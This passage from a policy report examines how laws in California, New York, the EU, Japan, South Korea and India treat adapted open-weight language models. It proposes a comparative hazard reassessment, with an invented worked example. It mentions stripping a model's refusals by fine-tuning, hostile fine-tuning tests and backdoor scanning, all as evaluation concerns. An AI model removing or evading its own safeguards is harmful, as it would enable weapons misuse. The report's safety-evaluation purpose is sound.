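No language project described so far has used even a tenth of these amounts. SB 1047 would still have made someone responsible for the Thai model, whereas in the EU a derivative below the threshold can have no provider of its own.

The final text had a drafting problem that affected most adaptations. It listed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the $800,000 Thai adaptation was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless the company combined it with other software. The legislators probably meant to include cheaper fine-tuning. The original developer still had to describe how it tested the risks of "post-training modifications", which included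 fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, regardless of cost.

### What the original developer would have had to test

Before training began, the developer needed a written safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The developer then had to assess the finished model, take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause such harm, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an independent audit every year.

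Developers of open models objected that they could not control what happened after a download. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that supports open AI development, criticized an early draft of the bill that required developers to be able to shut down every derivative. The draft also denied an exemption to any model that outside experts could make hazardous by fine-tuning it. The Alliance argued that fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model".

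Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) asked legislators to reconsider the duty to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Meta complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter warning that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse.

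The final text addressed some of this by limiting the shutdown duty to derivatives that the developer controlled and requiring reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance. It also excluded harm that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating or releasing the model.

The remaining disagreement was over releases that a developer could not show to be safe. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Meta probably could not stop people from fine-tuning away a model's refusals, so the only way to comply might have been to keep the weights private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought a developer that could not meet the standard should not release the weights. Understanding AI found this persuasive if large models threaten human survival but much less so for ordinary risks, and compared such a restriction to banning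 trucks because someone might turn one into a bomb.

The objection that nobody can test for derivatives has weakened since 2024. OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning test of gpt-oss showed that a developer can at least measure what a capable attacker might achieve with a given budget. SB 1047 would have ended the original developer's responsibility at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $50 million of computing at the prices assumed above, and that limit could have served as the test budget. The objection remains strong for derivatives that add knowledge, because the original developer has not seen the new corpus.

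### SB 53 and the missing developer

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Assembly describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The law's definition of a frontier model seems at first to include derivatives. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. By this definition, the Thai adaptation of the 400-billion-parameter model would also be a frontier model.

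But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, at least that much compute to train the model. This most naturally means that the person's own compute has to reach the threshold. The Thai company used less than half a percent of that amount, so on that reading it would have no duties. To become a frontier developer by adaptation alone, it would have to spend about $170 million on computing.

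Under the two definitions, a frontier model can also have no frontier developer. If the original model took 9.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, it was below the threshold and its developer had no duties for it. The Thai company's training would bring the total above 10²⁶, but neither company would have used that much itself. A court could read the definitions differently. The New York law has the same definitions, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether that brings them within the law.

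SB 53 is less clear about whether the original developer has to consider derivatives made by others. It does not expressly require developers to test them, but it defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", and its definition of catastrophic risk includes foreseeable harm to which deployment materially contributes. It is easy to foresee that someone will remove the refusals from an open-weight model. A developer that ignored this would have trouble claiming that it had assessed the risk of releasing the weights, but the law lets developers choose how to assess that risk.

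A frontier developer whose group has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic information, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. If Meta had trained the 400-billion-parameter model and adapted it to Thai itself, it would have to decide whether the change was substantial enough to require a new report. It would not have to decide this for an independent Thai company's version.

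SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Both exclude harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but SB 53 does not count other general-purpose models as a source. Under SB 1047, a developer could have claimed this exclusion by pointing to a smaller open model that gave the same answer.

The larger limitation is SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which probably excludes many of the open-weight models that people adapt. OpenAI used about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, less than 4% of the threshold. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate it would need almost 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. That is more than ten times the largest training corpus in the European Commission's examples. Reinforcement learning could add a great deal of compute, so this estimate is not conclusive.

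California's legislature noted in the law that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might become dangerous and require more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, one kind of derivative, a model distilled from a frontier model, could itself count as a frontier model even if the distillation took little compute. Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, could have qualified if Muse Spark did. Cooley reports that the amendments Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 removed that provision.

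| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Own compute at which an adapting developer has duties | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if it costs more than $10 million | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Original developer must test for others' modifications | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No, removed in March 2026 |
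| Independent audit | Yes | No | No, removed in March 2026 |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The exemption does not cover a university in Tokyo, but such a university would hardly need it, since it is very unlikely to use 10²⁶ FLOP.

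The Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm. If a derivative contributed to an attack, Meta could blame the company that retrained the model. That might be fair if the company had added the dangerous knowledge, but the Act would not normally have required the company to look for it.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, including further reporting requirements. Cooley notes that California gave its own agency no similar power. In the same analysis, Cooley reports that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, which could affect both statutes.

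### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is binding law, but it mainly directs the government to promote and study AI. Businesses that develop or use AI have to cooperate with official measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then issue guidance or advice. The Act sets no fines, has no compute threshold and does not require anyone to test for severe misuse.

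Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries updated to version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, contain the practical advice for companies. They divide businesses into developers, providers and users according to what each does. The Swallow team fits the description of a developer even though someone else trained the original model. The size of the adaptation does not affect this classification, and the only consequence of being a developer is that the advice for developers applies.

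That advice covers severe misuse, at least for the strongest models. The guidelines incorporate the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), a factsheet from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), lists the process among the country's main international commitments. The process's code of conduct advises organisations that develop advanced AI systems to test whether their models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. The code sets no numerical threshold for "advanced". It would be hard to call an 8-billion-parameter Swallow model advanced, but the derivative of gpt-oss-120b more plausibly qualifies, and its developers could cite the code as a reason to run the biology comparison that their model card lacks.

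### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and a presidential decree, both binding, took effect on 22 January 2026. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* places the science ministry's notices, which contain detailed requirements, below the Act and decree, followed by guidelines with methods and examples. The guidelines are not binding, but they are the best evidence of how the ministry will apply the law.

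Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a company that adapts an existing model can easily count as a developer. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the term covers companies that create an AI system and companies whose modifications significantly affect its performance. Swallow-style retraining that raised scores by several points would probably count as such a modification. The law also applies to foreign businesses whose AI may affect users in Korea.

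Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, names Naver and OpenAI as developers and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on existing models, as a company that only uses AI. These cases are simpler than that of a company that retrains someone else's weights and then runs a service on them, which would fall into both categories. The technology industry group CCIA (2025) complained that the draft decree blurred these roles and asked the ministry to separate the duties of those who build a system from those of companies that put it into a service.

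The duties closest to a release assessment apply only to high-performance AI. BKL, a Korean law firm, lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it could have a broad and material effect on human life, safety and fundamental rights.

Responsibility starts with the developer that trained the system but can pass to a company that substantially modifies it. Eichen's examples include retraining at least a third of the parameters, fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risk profile, and changing its architecture.

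Continued pretraining can pass Korea's threshold of a third of the parameters while staying far below the EU's threshold of a third of the compute, because it usually adjusts all of a model's parameters, however small the corpus. The Thai company in the earlier example used 0.4% of the original model's compute but would have retrained all of its parameters. If the company offered the model in Korea and the model met the three conditions, the company could take on the full safety duties.

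The parameter test can also miss dangerous changes to a model. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, which takes little compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Someone could use it to add knowledge from dangerous biology papers while training perhaps 1% as many parameters as the model has. The example about a changed risk profile would cover that case, but a company would have to measure the risk to know that the example applied.

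A responsible developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. According to Eichen, these risks include potential misuse, and the ways to identify them include red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The developer must update its assessments every quarter and file documents with the ministry, and must file again within one month if a modification increases the risk. These rules would require a developer that adapts a model to look for severe misuse where it is foreseeable, but as Eichen describes them, they do not prescribe a particular biology or cyberattack test.

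Most language-adapted models will not reach this stage, because the original models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Act sets separate duties for AI used in sensitive areas such as healthcare, loans and hiring. The guideline on those duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, uses recruitment as its worked example. A Korean derivative of Qwen that screened job applicants could therefore face more checks than one that answered questions about pathogens.

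The ministry can request data, inspect companies and order corrections. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines in the first year. A corrective order is likely to matter more to a company that sells in Korea.

### India

India has no general AI statute. The electronics ministry's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, are voluntary and conclude that existing laws can deal with many of the risks. They recommend clarifying how India's information technology law applies to developers, deployers and users, but they do not specify when retraining a model transfers responsibility.

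Whether a company like Sarvam AI counts as a developer therefore depends on ordinary usage and general law. Sarvam retrained Mistral Small for Indian languages and released the result as Sarvam-M in 2025. Most people would call it the developer of Sarvam-M, but the guidelines impose no duty on a company for being a developer. They advise companies to assess risks, which include malicious use and threats to national security, publish transparency reports and offer a way to complain. They do not require companies to test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks before releasing it.

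### What the safety institutes can test

Japan, South Korea and India each have an AI safety institute. South Korea's AI Basic Act has an article devoted to its institute, according to the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Japan set up its institute in 2024 within a government technology agency. India's government announced its institute, a network of universities and research bodies, in January 2025. The country's governance guidelines give the institute a role in research, standards and testing.

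The institutes' published work is mostly about AI systems in general. Japan's institute issued guides to safety evaluation and red teaming in 2024. The guides recommend repeating evaluations during development and use, which would be a reason to test a model again after adapting it, but they do not explain how to compare a derivative with its original.

South Korea's institute has translated and explained the EU's code of practice. 최, 송 and colleagues caution in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서* that the guide is unofficial and may contain their own interpretations. It lets Korean developers read about the code's test for models that are as safe as an assessed one, though Korean law does not oblige them to use it. The science ministry and the country's internet security agency issued a separate guide to AI security red teaming, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science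 and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026).

India's institute is at an earlier stage. The projects the government selected for funding in 2025 dealt with deepfake detection, bias and security testing of language models.

These institutes have come closest to addressing adaptation in a 2025 joint exercise that included Japan and South Korea. The participants tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Japanese and Korean, to see how well the models' safeguards worked outside English. Both were original models, so the exercise could not show the effects of retraining, but it produced a method that an institute could use to test both an original model and its derivative.

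None of the institutes needs a legal power to test an open-weight derivative. An institute in Tokyo could test Swallow without asking the Swallow team, although it might lack the private hazard questions and a full list of what went into the training corpus. South Korea's ministry can demand information from companies under the Act, while Japan and India would largely have to ask for it.

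## Proposals for who should reassess an adapted model

No statute requires anyone to test most small adaptations for severe misuse, so testing is largely voluntary. Published guidance gives a role to the original developer, the adapting developer, a government safety institute and the platform that hosts the weights.

Most of this guidance is about attackers. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, covers only deliberate misuse, although a well-meaning developer can produce a model that someone else misuses. The UK AI Security Institute bases its case for full-access audits on adversarial fine-tuning. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, warns that downstream developers can fine-tune a model to bypass its guardrails, but its examples are bad actors who want fake images for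 harassment or fraud. Casper and colleagues name benign fine-tuning and negligent use as risks, but the tests they discuss mostly simulate harmful tampering. Özcan and colleagues come closest to addressing language projects, warning that small, well-meant changes can weaken safeguards unnoticed. They mainly recommend better safeguards and stricter decisions about releasing the original model.

### The original developer

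NIST addresses its guidelines mainly to original developers because they know most about a model's design, development and baseline capabilities. These developers may also have private hazard tests, specialists who can interpret the results, and the original model's scores for comparison. However, they do not have the corpus used to adapt the model, and they often don't know that a derivative exists.

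A company that had to assess every derivative would face costs with no fixed limit. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month, and OpenAI cannot tell which of them lead to a retrained model. A company could limit the cost by requiring its approval before anyone adapts the model, which would give it a veto over language projects, or by keeping its weights private.

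One assessment can serve many derivatives if the developer publishes enough of it. A worst-case test after hostile fine-tuning partly serves this purpose. NIST recommends that developers publish their test methods and results, their criteria for filtering training data, and the steps that downstream developers should take. The filtering criteria would be especially useful to a language project, which could check whether its corpus restores material the original developer removed.

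Few developers publish this much. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models in 2025, one from each organisation. Six developers mentioned curating data for safety, two of them in three sentences or fewer. The developers may have done more than they reported.

### The adapting developer

The adapting developer knows the new corpus and can still change the model before release if a test reveals a problem. NIST warns that AI systems may inherit misuse risks from the models they are built on, and advises adapting developers to start from whatever the original developer has shared. It tells them to consult the rest of its guidelines if necessary, with particular attention to safeguards and monitoring. It singles out the part on measuring hazardous capability for outside evaluators, but not for adapting developers.

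The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon and Meta, has a similar emphasis. Its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) suggests that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to downstream developers. As with Meta's filters, anyone who downloads the derivative can leave these measures out.

Small derivatives may fall outside NIST's guidelines. The definition of a dual-use foundation model requires at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes an 8-billion-parameter Swallow model but not necessarily a 70-billion-parameter one.

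An adapting developer is not an ideal assessor, because it wants to publish its model and may employ nobody who can judge an answer about virology. NIST acknowledges that even foundation model developers may lack such expertise, partly because information about some weapons risks is closely guarded. But a team does not need a virologist to find out whether two models score differently on the same questions, and if it publishes its scores and testing code, others can repeat the comparison. Running a few thousand short questions also takes far less than a thousandth of the compute needed to train the same model on 200 billion tokens.

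### A government institute

Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to lead work on risk thresholds and documented test methods. They recommend the UK institute's "safety case" approach, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a defined safety standard. For a language-adapted model, the safety case could be a short argument that the original was below the risk threshold and that the derivative is no more capable of causing harm.

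Governments also know things that companies do not. NIST notes that they have sensitive information about threat actors and past incidents, and that agencies can study some misuse risks in classified settings. An institute can use this knowledge to judge whether a higher test score would matter to a real attacker. But having an institute check thousands of ordinary derivatives would be expensive, and most of them are probably harmless.

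National institutes also have different priorities. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described Britain's institute as strongly committed to frontier safety, Singapore's as more interested in particular applications, and America's as facing an uncertain future. People anywhere can download a derivative that the local institute chose not to test. Özcan and colleagues propose that the international network of institutes agree on common standards. They also suggest pairing institutes with national security agencies, so that an institute can turn classified findings into guidance without revealing them. For language adaptation, the institute could simply say how large a gain on a public test would make it want to examine a model.

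### The hosting platform

A hosting platform has access to every model people upload to it. Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. NIST advises platforms to adopt terms of service that reduce misuse, and to monitor for misuse and report it. It also suggests that developers of open weights work with platforms to deal with versions "intended to increase misuse". That description would not cover a Thai model that had learned virology from a medical library without being intended for misuse.

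Platforms already run some automated checks on models. Guardian, a Protect AI scanner that works with Hugging Face, looks for backdoors and for attacks that occur when someone runs the model. According to Özcan and colleagues, it has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models. Such a scan protects people who download the files, but it does not test what information about pathogens the model can provide.

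Casper and colleagues doubt that platforms could easily do much more. They report that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle even to find and remove models that break their content policies. Working out how all the models on such a site are related would take millions of comparisons with current methods, which also do not handle models made by merging several others.

Checking whether two particular models are related takes much less work. A platform could ask each uploader to name the original model, and could then test that claim with a single comparison. It could also ask for a summary of the added data and any hazard test results, and show on the model's page when these were missing. An attacker would probably lie or use another site, but well-meaning developers have little reason to do either, and a form would reach most of them with little effort.

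### A comparative reassessment

None of the four has to carry out the whole reassessment alone. The procedure below starts with a comparison that takes little effort and brings in specialists only if the results warrant it. Several of its parts come from published guidance, but their combination and their use for language-adapted models are original to this report.

Large developers already commonly compare a new model with models that have been evaluated before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls these comparisons "relative capability assessments". NIST recommends them especially to organisations with limited resources. In NIST's example, laboratory studies have shown that one model gives substantial help with making viruses, and a developer shows that its own model does significantly worse than the first on questions about laboratory problems.

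The developer who adapts a model usually has to show that the derivative is not materially more capable than the original, which the original's developer has judged acceptable. This takes more care than showing a difference, because a test too small to detect a gain will usually seem to show that there was none.

1. Give the original and the derivative the same hazard questions, in English and in the new language, with refusals removed from both. NIST recommends starting with inexpensive automated tests, and testing models both with and without safeguards. Using two languages is an addition for adapted models.
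2. Review the added data. NIST advises developers to avoid overlap between training data and test questions, and to measure any that remains. An adapting developer should also look for large collections on biology, chemistry and computer security.
3. Test refusals separately by giving the finished models harmful requests in both languages. NIST recommends having a red team try to get past the safeguards as well.
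4. Go on to expert testing only if hazardous capability has risen. NIST similarly recommends more costly and precise tests when the first ones are inconclusive or suggest a risk.

For multiple-choice questions, the developer can compare the probabilities of the answer letters, as Reflection AI did in chemistry. Open questions are harder, but the developer could fine-tune the original and the derivative in the same way until they stop refusing, and keep those copies private. If it removed refusals more thoroughly from the derivative, the difference in scores could be mistaken for new knowledge.

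The data review helps explain the scores. A derivative might score higher because its corpus contained the test questions, in which case the gain would be little evidence of hazardous ability. The same gain would be much more worrying if the corpus instead contained 50,000 virology papers.

Weaker refusals call for a different response from a gain in knowledge. The adapting developer can retrain refusals without consulting a virologist if the original model's assessment did not depend on them. If it did, the developer should restore the refusals and retest them before release, or treat the derivative as unassessed.

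### A worked example

Suppose a university in Hanoi adapts a model to Vietnamese. The original model's developer has reported that, with refusals removed, the model answers 50% of a set of biology questions correctly, and that it would not have released a model that scored 60%. The university gives both the original and the derivative 400 questions from the same set. Before looking at the results, it decides to accept the derivative without expert advice if the possible gain is less than 5 points, half the margin between 50% and 60%. These numbers are invented.

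A score of 50% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the university treated the two scores as independent, a 95% interval for the difference would extend about 7 points either way, which is too wide to be useful. But both models answered the same questions, so the university can count just those on which one was right and the other wrong. If the derivative alone is right on *b* questions and the original alone on *c*, out of *n* questions in total, then:

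gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table gives three possible results in English, depending on what the university added to the model:

| Added text | Only derivative right | Only original right | Gain in points | 95% interval | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and fiction | 32 | 28 | 1.0 | −2.8 to 4.8 | Rely on the original assessment |
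| School and university textbooks | 36 | 24 | 3.0 | −0.8 to 6.8 | Ask more questions |
| Medical journals | 42 | 18 | 6.0 | 2.3 to 9.7 | Expert testing |

With news and fiction, the whole interval is below 5 points, so the university can rely on the original assessment for this hazard. With textbooks, the derivative may have gained nothing, or it may have gained more than the university decided to accept. Asking 1,600 questions instead of 400 would halve the standard error. If the models differed at the same rate, the interval would then be 1.1 to 4.9 points, which would show a real gain small enough for the university to accept. However, WMDP has fewer than 1,600 questions on biology.

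The result for medical journals justifies expert testing. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, and the interval's upper end is close to the full 10-point margin. The gain alone does not show that the derivative is dangerous, since NIST cautions that easy-to-run benchmarks can suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm. The experts would need to find out whether the derivative had also become better at practical work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

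If the original scored 36% in Vietnamese and the medical derivative scored 52%, much of the 16-point rise could come from better Vietnamese. The university should also compare the derivative's Vietnamese score with the original's English score, in case the derivative can use any new knowledge only in Vietnamese. In this example, those two scores differ by 2 points, well within the sampling error, so the Vietnamese results do not add clear evidence of new knowledge. They do show that more people could use the model's knowledge.

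If the original developer had not published a limit, it would be safer to seek advice about any gain whose interval excludes zero.

A platform should not run this test on everything it hosts. By the same arithmetic, a derivative that has gained no capability still has about a 2.5% chance of a result that calls for expert testing, so 200,000 such derivatives would produce about 5,000 false alarms. An adapting developer can check for a false alarm by comparing the result with what it knows about its corpus and repeating the test with new questions before it requests expert testing.

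### Access to tests and experts

The university could run the first comparison with public questions, but these are less useful for strong models. If the original model already answers nearly all of them correctly, a derivative cannot score much higher. NIST notes that tasks much simpler than real misuse are often of limited value because the best models already match human experts on them. Owners of harder tests tend to restrict access to them.

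There are good reasons for the restrictions. Detailed questions about weapons could help an attacker, and questions that leak onto the web can end up in later models' training data. NIST suggests sharing some information only with a limited group of organisations and evaluators. It adds that US export controls and the rules on dual-use research may affect how people communicate about biological and chemical tests. This could hinder a university in Hanoi even if an American test owner wanted to help.

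The owner could avoid handing over the questions by running the test itself. The university plans to publish the weights anyway, so it could send them to the owner a few weeks early and receive only the scores for the two models. OpenAI used a similar arrangement when SecureBio helped test gpt-oss. For the Vietnamese half of the comparison, the owner would also need a trusted translator who understands virology.

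A test owner could also approve testers individually. Özcan and colleagues note that dbGaP and UK Biobank let only approved researchers use sensitive biomedical data, and they suggest similar rules for downloading the most capable AI models. A test owner could apply the same rules to access to its questions. A university that already handles patient data might find the requirements familiar, but a start-up with five employees would probably struggle to meet them.

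Existing arrangements mostly connect large developers, governments and specialist evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and grants for work on AI and biological risk that June. Its *Annual Report* (2025) lists information-sharing as one of its central tasks, alongside best practices and support for science. The American and British institutes have run joint pilot studies in which, according to NIST, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could use Python and specialist software. The EU's AI Office has announced a network of model evaluators, mainly to support enforcement, and Özcan and colleagues would like it to develop methods for open-weight models too. None of these arrangements appears to give small developers that adapt models access to restricted tests.

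Outside expertise is easier to obtain than test questions. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessors can add specialist knowledge and independence, but that they complement a developer's own safety work rather than replace it. A small team may have no safety process to complement, but it can still run the public comparison, test refusals and keep a record of its data. An outside virologist could then work on the cases that need one, but would still depend on the team to report honestly what went into the corpus.
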